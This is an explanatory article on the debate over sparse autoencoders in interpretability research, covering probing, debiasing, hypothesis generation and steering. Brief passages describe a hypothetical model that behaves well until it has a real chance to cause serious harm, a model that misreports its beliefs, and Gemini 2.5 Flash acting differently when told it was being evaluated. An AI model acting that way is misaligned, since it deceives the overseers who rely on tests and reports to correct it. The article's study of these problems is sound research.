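This result is harder to explain away than the earlier ones because the baselines included an attention probe. Pooling is also less of an issue when the probe classifies each token separately. But outside researchers cannot repeat the test without the messages from Rakuten's users. The test also does not directly show whether a sparse linear probe can beat a dense one, because some of the classifiers were not linear. Random forests and XGBoost split on one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw coordinates because each latent may stand for a concept. Decision trees also worked better on latents than on raw activations in Anthropic's experiments.

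Goodfire was surprised by its result and suggested several explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The SAE was small for the model, and Goodfire expects larger SAEs to divide concepts into narrower latents that generalise less well from little data. The task was to classify single tokens, while earlier studies had classified whole prompts. Much of the data was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

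Goodfire tested part of the language explanation. On data like the training data, SAE probes did better than raw-activation probes in Japanese and in the mixed set, but not in English alone. The comparison is imperfect because the team used different SAEs for different languages and a different version of Llama for Japanese. In another experiment, the team deliberately mislabeled some of the personal details in the training data. SAE probes then generally did better than raw-activation probes, even in English, whereas the 113-dataset study had found no such benefit under label noise.

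Other studies do not show that SAE probes generally handle changes of language better. Anthropic's SAE probe did better on translated and encoded prompts. OpenAI's SAE probes transferred poorly from English to other languages, and the "living room" latent failed in French. Goodfire's probes were trained on both English and Japanese, so their success does not show that SAE latents carry a concept across languages.

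## Samuel Marks's objection that probing was the wrong test

In most of the comparisons, SAE probes rarely beat a good simple probe. Researchers disagreed more about what this shows about SAEs. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the main objection to Neel Nanda on X within two days of the March 2025 post. Marks also collaborated with DeepMind staff. He co-wrote a 2025 workshop paper with Nanda and Rajamanoharan on removing concepts from a model during finetuning, according to ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers.

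Tom McGrath of Goodfire began the exchange by asking what DeepMind meant by "fundamental SAE research". Nanda answered that the probing experiment had tested the hope for a crisp and complete decomposition, and Marks disagreed.

### What a perfect SAE could still fail to do

Marks's argument has four steps:

1. DeepMind's sparse probes had to rely on a few latents, and its dense probes did not. The experiment therefore tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small number of sensible concepts.
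2. That idea could be false even if an SAE were perfect, with every latent readable and nothing missing.
3. Poor results from sparse probes therefore do not show that the SAE failed to find the model's concepts.
4. They show a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there was never a strong reason to expect it to help.

Marks still thought the experiments were worth doing. He wrote that the idea in the first step might have turned out to be true, although he found the arguments for it fairly weak.

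Smith and colleagues had already gone some way towards the second step by raising doubts about an ideal SAE. They had expected sparse probes to do well because they assumed that harmful intent combines a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. Improving an SAE could not make that assumption true.

A toy example, invented here for illustration, shows how a perfect SAE could fail. Suppose an SAE has 100 independent latents, $z_1$ to $z_{100}$, each of which tracks one of the model's concepts without error and has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The concept a researcher wants to detect is their equal sum, $c = z_1 + \dots + z_{100}$. A probe limited to 20 latents can do no better than $s = z_1 + \dots + z_{20}$, and its correlation with the concept is

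$$\text{corr}(s, c) = \frac{20\sigma^2}{\sqrt{20\sigma^2 \cdot 100\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$$

If a text counts as positive when $c$ is above its median, and both sums are roughly normally distributed, the sparse probe's AUROC is about 0.70. A dense probe that uses all 100 directions could reach 1.0.

The example matches DeepMind's results only in part. A 20-latent probe on the toy concept would do badly on every kind of data, whereas DeepMind's fell behind only on the OOD set. The argument also does not explain why the dense probe had a lower OOD score on SAE reconstructions. A perfect SAE would lose nothing in reconstruction, so the lower score reflects a fault in the SAE, however many latents the task needs. Marks later clarified that he objected only to experiments that use the SAE solely to restrict a probe to a few latents.

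Demian Till made a similar argument in a comment on the 113-dataset study. He imagined an "ideal" SAE with no reconstruction error, in which each latent matches exactly one of the model's most basic concepts. With one for every component of a model, researchers could basically understand how the model works. Yet Till doubted that it would do well in the study, for three reasons:

- The model may represent the relevant concept at a layer other than the one the study used.
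- The model may not represent the concept as a direction at any layer. Till's tentative example was whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first.
- The concept may be a combination of many basic ones, as in the toy example.

In each case, the baselines can compensate by adding up many weakly related directions, and some can also combine them non-linearly, but a k-sparse probe can use only k latents. A fixed layer therefore hurts SAE probes more than it hurts the baselines. Till proposed letting every method choose from a range of layers. One person who replied to him agreed that the fixed layer somewhat favoured the dense probes but doubted that a fairer choice would make much difference.

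Till's first two reasons are weaker against DeepMind's own experiment because the near-perfect probe was linear, so the information was available in a simple form at the layer DeepMind used. His third reason still applies, because a linear probe can succeed by adding up many small contributions.

### Nanda's replies

Nanda replied that the probing result was only one part of his case against SAEs. He did not try to show that a perfect SAE would have passed the probing test. He admitted it was awkward to announce a broad change of mind together with the experiment that had made the strongest impression.

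He also defended the experiment as evidence. He argued that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He thought a large gap between SAEs and linear probes could arise either because harmful intent is not one of the model's own concepts or because the SAEs were poor, and both possibilities make SAEs less useful. This argument depends on the gap being large, and DeepMind's descriptions of its size differ.

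Finally, Nanda argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

Marks and Nanda were partly answering different questions. Marks asked what the experiment shows about the quality of an SAE's latents, and his reasoning on that question is sound for the sparse probes. Nanda was deciding what a research team should work on. A tool that keeps failing at useful tasks is a poor choice, whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the team should work on instead. If interpretability of any kind has little to add to harmful-intent detection, replacing SAEs with another interpretability method will not help.

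The argument from the overall record also depends on which tasks researchers tried. Marks thought the field had chosen poorly, picking applications where interpretability had no realistic chance of an advantage. If he is right, repeated failures on those tasks are weak evidence against SAEs. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged the problem of task choice in their post, comparing themselves to people with a hammer looking for a nail. They wrote that one success might be cherry-picked and that one failure might come from a task that does not suit SAEs.

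### What it means when a simple method wins

Marks did accept that strong baselines had made SAEs look less impressive. He proposed a rule for deciding how far the damage extends. When a simple method does as well as an SAE, researchers can learn two things:

- The task was easier than they thought, so success at it is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful.
- There are fewer tasks than they thought on which interpretability beats the alternatives, so the whole field matters less.

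Marks thought the lesson of a strong simple baseline depended on whether the baseline was itself a form of interpretability. In the 113-dataset study, a linear probe had exposed spurious patterns, as SAEs had. Using a probe this way is arguably interpretability, so the result mostly moves credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. In an Anthropic study of a model with a hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning had also proved a good baseline. That method does not look inside the model, so Marks took the result almost entirely as a sign that people need interpretability less.

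Marks counted DeepMind's dense probe as a non-interpretability baseline, even though it reads the model's activations, because the team used it only to classify prompts and learned nothing from the direction the probe found. He was consistent with this in a later post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (Marks, 2025), where he reserves the word "interpretability" for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation.

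Under the rule, DeepMind's result counts less against SAEs in particular and more against interpretability as a whole. The rule protects SAEs only from criticism over failures of this kind. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and latents without a clear meaning should lower people's opinion of SAEs specifically, if they had not expected these faults.

He also described a version of the experiment that he would have considered fair, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use, or which it must ignore. The SAE would then contribute something a dense probe cannot, because nobody can read through a dense probe's thousands of weights and remove the bad ones. Marks and his colleagues had already tried having a person choose which latents the classifier must ignore.

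### Removing a gender cue

Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), comes from the 2024 paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A probe trained on such data can succeed by detecting gender. The usual remedies need examples that separate the two properties, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such examples are available.

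It starts from a linear probe trained on the biased biographies, using the activations of the small model Pythia-70M averaged over all tokens. The researchers then:

1. calculate which SAE latents, across the model's components, most affect the probe's accuracy;
2. read those latents and mark the ones irrelevant to the profession, such as latents for gendered words;
3. set the marked latents to zero while the model runs;
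4. if they wish, retrain the probe on the same biased data with those latents still switched off.

With the retraining step, SHIFT reached 93% accuracy on test data where gender and profession were unrelated, the same as a probe trained on unbiased data. Marks considered this the best kind of evidence for interpretability because he knew of only one other technique that could work under the same restrictions.

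Some readers of Marks's earlier post on the general problem, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (2024), doubted that the restrictions were as strict as they looked. One objected in the comments that the SAEs had learned from a huge general text collection, which must include plenty of male nurses, so the missing examples might have entered through the SAE. The reply was that people could probably interpret the latents about as well from the biased biographies alone. This was an expectation rather than a test result, and it concerned only how people interpret the latents, not how the SAE had learned them.

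*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (Hua, 2025) raised a stronger challenge by showing that a much simpler method gave most of the benefit of the original experiment, which removed 55 latents. The simpler method removed only the ten of those latents that came from an SAE placed directly after the embedding layer, where the model turns each token into a vector before it has processed any context. Latents there can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she" or "his".

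Hua then deleted pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text, without using SAEs.

| Method | Accuracy on unbiased test data |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on biased data | 63% |
| SHIFT without retraining, all 55 latents removed | 88.5% |
| The same, only the 10 embedding latents removed | 85.6% |
| The same, only the other 45 latents removed | 84% |
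| SHIFT with retraining | 93% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 (as in SHIFT) | 86.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% |
| Probe trained on unbiased data | 93% |

Which set of latents Hua removed made a larger difference to accuracy for the group that each classifier handled worst. Accuracy for that group was 72.3% when he removed the ten embedding latents and 58.5% when he removed the other 45.

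Word deletion matched SHIFT's best score only at layer 1. At layer 4, where SHIFT had worked, word deletion was clearly worse than SHIFT with retraining. The baseline therefore benefited from a choice of layer, the same freedom Till wanted for SAE probes, though anyone using word deletion in practice could choose the layer. With a different model, Hua got 92.7% from the embeddings alone, so the task hardly requires a language model. He concluded that the dataset was too easy to show whether SHIFT works, and did not claim that SHIFT is a bad method.

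Marks accepted the criticism. He had cited Hua's result in the exchange with Nanda as an example of a baseline that had changed his mind. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* (Marks, 2025), published on 31 March, he compared the result to the history of saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. They looked convincing until researchers found that a network with random weights produced equally convincing ones, which suggested that the method did little more than detect edges. Marks worried that SHIFT might also be "fancy token deletion". Even if deleting words failed on harder tasks, he pointed out, SHIFT might fail on them too. In a comment on Hua's post, he said he saw only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and he proposed comparing it with word deletion on a dataset of Amazon reviews.

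Researchers have since turned the kind of test Marks prefers into a standard score called Spurious Correlation Removal. It builds on SHIFT and is part of SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, found the score too unreliable at its usual settings to be used for evaluating SAEs. The most reliable measure it examined was a form of k-sparse probing, the kind of test Marks had objected to. This does not answer his objection, because a test can rank SAEs consistently without measuring what makes them useful.

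### Whether anyone lacks the data

Marks maintained that Hua's result did not undermine the underlying idea. In the forum discussion, he wrote that interpretability is mostly valuable for overseeing how a model thinks when no available data isolates that thinking. A commenter asked whether this situation arises in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of work, and the commenter expected that putting the same effort into creating data would usually solve the problem.

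The biographies support the commenter's view. In the post of 31 March, Marks distinguished a "fair fight", in which every method gets the same limited data, from a "no holds barred" contest, in which a rival may collect more. He wrote that SHIFT would certainly lose a no-holds-barred contest, because anyone could generate biographies of male nurses. He defended fair fights as a way to check that an insight into a model is real, even if the problem is artificial. DeepMind's project also supports the commenter's view, since the team dealt with the question-mark cue by cleaning its data and needed no special method to remove the cue from the probe.

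*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, from later in 2025, gives Marks's fullest answer. It describes three cases in which more data might not help:

- All the chest X-rays that show pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so a classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Fixing the data could mean moving sick patients.
- A model behaves well until it is certain that it has a real chance to do serious harm. Any test its developers can build may contain signs that the chance is not real.
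- A model reports what it thinks people believe instead of what it believes itself. Its developers can collect cases where the two differ but cannot tell which one the model is reporting.

The hospital case is an ordinary problem, and Marks based it on a published study. It supports his claim that isolating data can be hard to obtain, though it concerns medical images. The other two cases are closer to what safety researchers worry about, but they are hypothetical. It would also be hard to confirm that any method had worked on them, since no one would know the right answer. Researchers can get around this by deliberately training models to have a known flaw.

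In the same post, Marks offered a rule of thumb that if developers can easily produce and recognise a behaviour, ordinary machine learning will probably deal with it better than interpretability will. His examples included accurate classifiers and resistance to jailbreaks. The harmful requests in DeepMind's task are easy to collect and label, so by this rule the dense probe was likely to win from the start. However, the rule appeared after the result, and DeepMind had chosen the task because it thought SAEs might do better there.

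### What each side conceded

Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could be "substantially better" and asked Marks for suggestions. He was particularly interested in tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, partly because of Anthropic's hidden-objective study.

Another member of the DeepMind team wrote in the forum discussion that they no longer expected SAEs to find the "true" directions a model uses, and saw them as one more way to sort data without labels, like a clustering algorithm. SAEs can give a quick first impression of what is happening in a model, but they often divide things up in unhelpful ways, and a method trained with labels will probably do better once a researcher knows what to look for. The DeepMind researcher also largely accepted that strong baselines had weakened the case for interpretability as a whole, but thought methods that ignore a model's internals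 might not always be enough.

Marks replied that this was how he had treated SAEs all along. Since at least April 2024 he had argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, a rough and partial version should already be useful. But he acknowledged that many others had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He wrote that people with that hope "probably do have a big update to make."

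Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, came closest to Marks's broader reading. He agreed with most of what Marks had written and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. Since the early experiments he had done little mechanistic interpretability, working instead on evaluations and other uses of model internals. He still thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort the field had put into them.

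## The argument that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts

One of Nanda's three expectations was that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, and DeepMind's probing experiment had not tested it. In June 2025, Peng, Movva and three colleagues at Cornell and Berkeley based a general defence of SAEs on this expectation. Their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argued that SAEs had failed at one kind of task and succeeded at another.

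In the first kind of task, someone names a concept in advance and wants to detect it in a text, steer a model towards it, or remove a model's knowledge of it. In the second kind, a researcher wants to find concepts that nobody has named in advance. For example, they might have thousands of headlines with their click rates and want to know what the popular ones have in common. Peng and colleagues claim that SAEs are less effective than other methods at the first kind of task but powerful at the second.

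Peng and colleagues draw their negative evidence mainly from the 113-dataset study and from Wu and colleagues, who tested both detection and steering. To test detection, Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present. The positive evidence comes mainly from Peng and colleagues' own work on generating hypotheses and from Anthropic's tracing of how a model writes rhymes and adds numbers. They also cite Tjuatja and Neubig, who used an SAE to compare two versions of the language model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

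### Why the two kinds of task might differ

Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE can only lose information. Its latents $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ are calculated from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and nothing else, so for any concept $c$,

$$I(c;\, \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) \le I(c;\, \mathbf{x})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper makes the point in words, and the inequality is its standard form. The best possible classifier on the latents therefore cannot beat the best possible classifier on the activations.

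This explains why SAEs have no built-in advantage at detection, but not why they performed worse. Real probes learn from limited data and are usually linear, so they fall short of the best possible classifier. Researchers hoped SAEs would make the information easier to use, and the inequality does not rule that out. Goodfire's SAE probes for personal data beat probes on the raw activations.

Researchers can't use a probe to discover unknown concepts, because it finds only one direction, for a concept that someone has already labelled. They can use an SAE to get hundreds or thousands of candidate concepts, then sort them by any criterion, such as how well they predict clicks.

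Peng and colleagues add that an SAE's faults matter less when it is used for discovery. A latent that misses many of the texts containing its concept is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a good hypothesis, because the researcher can check the concept against the data and drop it if it fails. This check catches wrong suggestions, but if an SAE has no latent for a concept, the researcher won't see that concept suggested, and no later check will reveal the gap.

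The authors softened their position between versions. The original title ended with "Not to Act on Known Concepts", but the ICML 2026 version is called *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In the first abstract, they wrote that the distinction "cleanly separates" the negative and positive results. In the later one, they dropped "cleanly" and put SAEs' weakness on known concepts in an "even if" clause. They had already acknowledged in the first version that better methods might make SAEs more competitive on known concepts, citing new work on steering.

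### From headlines to hypotheses

The position paper's main positive example is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues released in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* in February 2025, before DeepMind's post. The same five people wrote both papers, so the position paper relies heavily on their own result.

One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that tested its headlines by showing different versions to visitors at random. The researchers paired the most and least clicked headlines for each article and used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for the final test. The method then has four steps:

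1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each headline into a vector of 1,536 numbers that summarises the whole text. The researchers train TopK SAEs on these vectors. For the headlines they used two small ones, with 256 and 32 latents.
2. They look for latents that predict which headline in a pair got more clicks, and keep 20.
3. GPT-4o reads ten headlines that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes a concept that separates them. It does this three times. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, checks each description on 200 examples, and the researchers keep the one that best matches the latent.
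4. GPT-4o-mini marks which of the held-out headlines contain each of the 20 concepts. The researchers then test whether those marks predict clicks. The SAE plays no part in this step.

For the second step, the researchers used the lasso, a form of regression that drops most of its inputs. With a numerical outcome such as a star rating, it finds the coefficients $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ that minimise

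$$\frac{1}{N}\,\|\mathbf{y} - Z\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_1$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ holds the outcomes of $N$ texts and $Z$ holds their latent values. The second term makes many coefficients exactly zero, and the researchers adjusted $\lambda$ until 20 remained.

The method selects latents but tests names, so it depends on how well each name fits its latent. Movva and colleagues proved a bound on what can go wrong. Let $Z$ now be 1 when a single latent is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the named concept, and let $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. They measure how well a latent predicts the outcome by its separation score,

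$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

and define $S(\hat{Z})$ for the concept in the same way. Then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Here precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. Suppose a latent has a separation score of 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the latent and the concept are each absent from 95% of texts. The right-hand side is then about 0.11, so the named concept must have a separation score of at least 0.19.

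Names are less accurate in practice. In an experiment on restaurant reviews, the researchers generated ten names for each of 20 latents, and the best names had a median F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines precision and recall and is never below the lower of the two, so if the names for headline latents were about as accurate, the bound would be at least 0.21. That is higher than the separation scores of 14 of the 15 concepts that passed the headline test. The theorem shows why accurate names matter, but the evidence for a hypothesis comes from the held-out test.

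### What the hypotheses predicted

Movva and colleagues also applied the method to star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews and to the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005–07. They compared it with three others:

- BERTopic sorts texts into topics by clustering their embeddings, and a language model names the topics.
- NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from embeddings, and a language model names the network's hidden units.
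- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, and asks for new ones based on the examples it gets wrong.

Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. A hypothesis counted as significant if it predicted the outcome after controlling for the other 19, at a threshold adjusted for the 20 tests. The table also shows how well all 20 hypotheses together predicted the outcome, measured by AUROC for headlines and speeches and by the share of variance explained (R²) for reviews.

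| Method | Headlines: significant / AUROC | Reviews: significant / R² | Speeches: significant / AUROC | Time and cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 | 905 minutes, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 | 575 minutes, $11.02 |

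In total, 45 of the 60 SAE hypotheses were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, the next best method. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the SAE method, but some of its hypotheses nearly restate the rating. One, for instance, is that the reviewer was disappointed with the dining experience.

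The count of significant hypotheses probably overstates how many different things the SAE found. Six of its 15 restaurant hypotheses are complaints about staff or service, including one about staff's "behavior or attitude" and another about "rude or unprofessional behavior". With 10,000 held-out reviews, hypotheses that mean nearly the same thing can each pass a significance test.

The comparison with prompting was also uneven. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, its default, to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to name latents. HypoGeniC and NLParam also learned from at most 20,000 texts, while the SAE had 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. Movva and colleagues set that limit because of cost, and it was still far more data than either method had used in its original paper. They estimated that running either method on all the reviews would cost over $500 and take 78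 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. An SAE computes all its latents for a text at once, while the other methods need a language model to check every hypothesis against every training text. The results are therefore better evidence that SAEs save time and money than that they find things a language model could not.

Two further tests used data with known answers. In the first, the researchers labelled Wikipedia articles positive if they belonged to one of five chosen topics, without giving the method the topics. HypotheSAEs identified two topics exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*, and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed New York state roads when the topic was roads in the north-eastern United States. Its average F1 score was 0.58, against 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two methods. In the second test, on congressional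 bills, it scored only slightly higher than BERTopic, 0.67 to 0.65.

Whether the hypotheses were new is harder to measure. The researchers tested whether the hypotheses improved on predictions from earlier studies of the same data. For Congress, 300 phrases that an older analysis had listed as typical of one party or the other identified a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant SAE hypotheses raised this to 0.74. For headlines, adding the SAE's 15 hypotheses to five from an earlier study that used a language model raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70. These gains show that the earlier lists were incomplete, but the additions would not necessarily surprise an expert. Some clearly would not, such as the finding that Democrats were more likely to criticise Republican leaders.

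The loss of information that Peng and colleagues blame for the poor probing results also appeared here. Predictions from all the SAE's latents had an AUROC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original headline embeddings. Most of the loss on restaurant reviews came later, when names replaced latents, while most of the loss on congressional speeches came from keeping only 20 latents. A researcher who wants readable hypotheses may accept such losses, but they would be a drawback in a detector.

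These SAEs are also quite different from the ones DeepMind tested. They describe whole texts instead of single tokens, and the researchers trained them on the texts they wanted to study. The SAEs behind the main results have fewer latents than the embeddings have dimensions, so they aren't the large dictionaries that the theory of superposition requires. Their success shows that sparse coding is a good way to summarise a dataset, but it provides little evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a language model uses.

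Other researchers have taken up the method, particularly for social science. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so it can account for other variables a researcher specifies. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs already trained on other text, so that the candidate concepts do not depend on the data under study, and tests many of these concepts at once. Slides from 2026 on the website of the NBER, a US economic research organisation, list HypotheSAEs among tools for economists. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws on the same idea to study machine-written text.

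### A toolkit from two of DeepMind's authors

Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had both worked on the March 2025 post, later co-wrote a paper in favour of using SAEs for discovery. The paper, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, December 2025), presents methods for analysing large collections of text, particularly the training data and outputs of language models.

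The researchers used one SAE for nearly everything, a Goodfire model with 65,536 latents for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. They ran each text through Llama and recorded each latent's highest activation across the text's tokens. The texts can come from anywhere, including other language models, because the aim is to describe the texts, not the model reading them.

About 4,000 of the latents had no description, possibly because Goodfire had removed many of those related to harmful content. This is a practical example of the missing-concept problem, because anyone using the toolkit to look for harmful material would not see those concepts on the list.

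The first method compares datasets by finding the latents that appear much more often in one than in another. A language model then rewrites the descriptions of the top 200 latents and summarises them. Jiang and colleagues compared different chatbots' answers to the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question about 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. In a separate test on coding problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash used structured thinking 19 points more often when it was told in a system prompt that it was being evaluated.

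For comparison, the researchers had a language model list differences between pairs of answers and then summarised or grouped its suggestions. Another language model checked how often each proposed difference occurred. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the prompting methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE's hypotheses also passed the check more often when the task was to tell one model from many others, but pass rates were similar on simpler comparisons.

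The second method looks for concepts that tend to appear together, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which latent $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both latents are. NPMI is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that only appear together. It can pick out very rare combinations. Suppose ten texts in a thousand are in Croatian, all ten contain emojis, and so do 50 of the other texts. The NPMI of Croatian and emojis is then about 0.61. The researchers ignored pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", because those are bound to appear together.

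They tested this by adding ten texts with unusual combinations, including Croatian with emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that was given the whole collection and asked for correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the texts were reordered.

The most useful example for developers comes from Tulu-3, an openly documented language model. In 10,000 examples from its training data, the researchers noticed that when latents for mathematics and lists were active in the prompt, a latent for "hope" tended to be active in the response. Many of the maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, including some coding problems. The prompting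 baseline had not detected the correlation.

Tulu's creators already knew about the phrase, however, because they had put it in the formatting instructions for the model that wrote the training data. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu to learn it. The SAE led the researchers to a side effect of that instruction, which was that certain kinds of prompt triggered the phrase.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption and other known faults of SAEs affect their methods too, and that SAEs cost more to run than ordinary embeddings.

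### Where the distinction fails

Several results do not fit the distinction that Peng and colleagues drew. In some, simpler methods did as well as SAEs on discovery tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find spurious patterns and wrong labels in their datasets, but then found that logistic regression exposed them too. This was discovery by the position paper's definition, because nobody had named those concepts in advance. In the Anthropic study of a model with a hidden objective, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was also a strong alternative to SAEs.

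Supporters of SAEs could reply that these were easy cases, and that an SAE should help more when there are several patterns to separate. The results for NLParam offer some support for this. NLParam is a more elaborate way of reading a trained classifier, in which a language model names several hidden units separately. It produced about half as many significant hypotheses as the SAE, but it had less training data on two of the three datasets. Movva and colleagues also did not test the simpler approach that had worked in the 113-dataset study.

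SAEs have also done well on known concepts in other work. Yeo and colleagues used them to detect disguised harmful requests, Goodfire used them to detect personal data, and some later steering studies were more favourable to SAEs than the study Peng and colleagues relied on.

Jiang and colleagues' own toolkit provides another example, a method that retrieves texts with a property the user describes, such as a model being stuck in a repetitive loop. The user already knows the concept here, and the SAE generally matched or beat the alternatives across six collections of 10,000 texts each. Ordinary embeddings tended to return texts *about* repetitive loops, while the SAE returned texts that were repetitive. The SAE worked best on texts similar to its chat training data, and combining it with the strongest alternative worked better than using either alone.

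The retrieval user knows the concept but has no labelled examples of it, so they can't train a dense probe. This suggests that whether SAEs are useful depends more on whether labels exist than on whether anyone knows the concept. DeepMind had thousands of prompts labelled for harmful intent, and its SAE probes did worse than dense probes. The hypothesis-generation datasets have labels for the outcome, such as clicks, but none for the concepts that might explain it. A member of DeepMind's team had drawn a similar distinction in the forum discussion, but it also has exceptions. Goodfire had labels for its synthetic training messages, and its SAE probes still outperformed dense probes.

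Another weakness in the position paper's evidence is that the negative and positive studies differ in more than the kind of task. The negative studies tested SAEs trained on a language model's activations against strong baselines, while HypotheSAEs used small SAEs trained on text embeddings. Peng and colleagues describe experiments that confirmed the explanations in Anthropic's work on rhyming and addition, but no comparison with another method of finding them. A more direct test would compare one SAE with one set of baselines on both kinds of task, using the same data.

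### What remains in dispute

Peng and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had deprioritised SAE research in response to the studies by Kantamneni, Wu and their co-authors. They did not mention DeepMind's own experiment or, more importantly, that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already seen promise in using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Smith and Nanda had never ruled out this use, and they followed it up when they joined the toolkit paper.

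The two groups therefore agree about much of what SAEs are good for. Peng and colleagues think discovery makes SAEs valuable across many fields, and most of their examples outside machine learning are from social science and medicine, such as finding which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare. DeepMind's team was deciding whether to keep trying to improve SAEs as a way to understand and monitor AI systems. Success with headlines doesn't settle that question, especially as HypotheSAEs used a standard TopK design and needed no advance in SAE research. The Tulu-3 result is closer to DeepMind's concerns because it explains something a language model does, but the explanation comes from examining the model's training data.

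It is also uncertain how long SAEs will keep their advantage over asking a language model directly. Movva and colleagues had reasoned that a language model could consider only a few examples at a time, but this limit matters less as models handle longer texts. The prompting baselines in both studies mainly used inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini in one and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other, which read the texts in batches. A stronger model that could also search the data and count phrases would be harder to beat, particularly at finding a literal pattern such as "I hope it is correct".

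## The dispute over steering

An SAE that is poor at detecting concepts could still be good at steering a model toward them. In the best-known public demonstration of SAEs, in May 2024, Anthropic steered Claude by raising the value of its Golden Gate Bridge latent and let the public talk to the altered model for a day. But one of the studies behind DeepMind's decision had found that SAE latents steered models far less well than a written instruction did. Researchers outside DeepMind have disputed that result more directly than any other.

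### How AxBench scored steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers. The benchmark came out in January 2025, two months before DeepMind's post. Most of its authors worked at Stanford and none at DeepMind, though they thanked Nanda for suggestions on selecting latents.

The researchers tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents along with automatically generated descriptions of them. Each concept was the description of one latent, and the researchers used that latent to steer. The SAE therefore had a latent for every concept, provided the descriptions were accurate.

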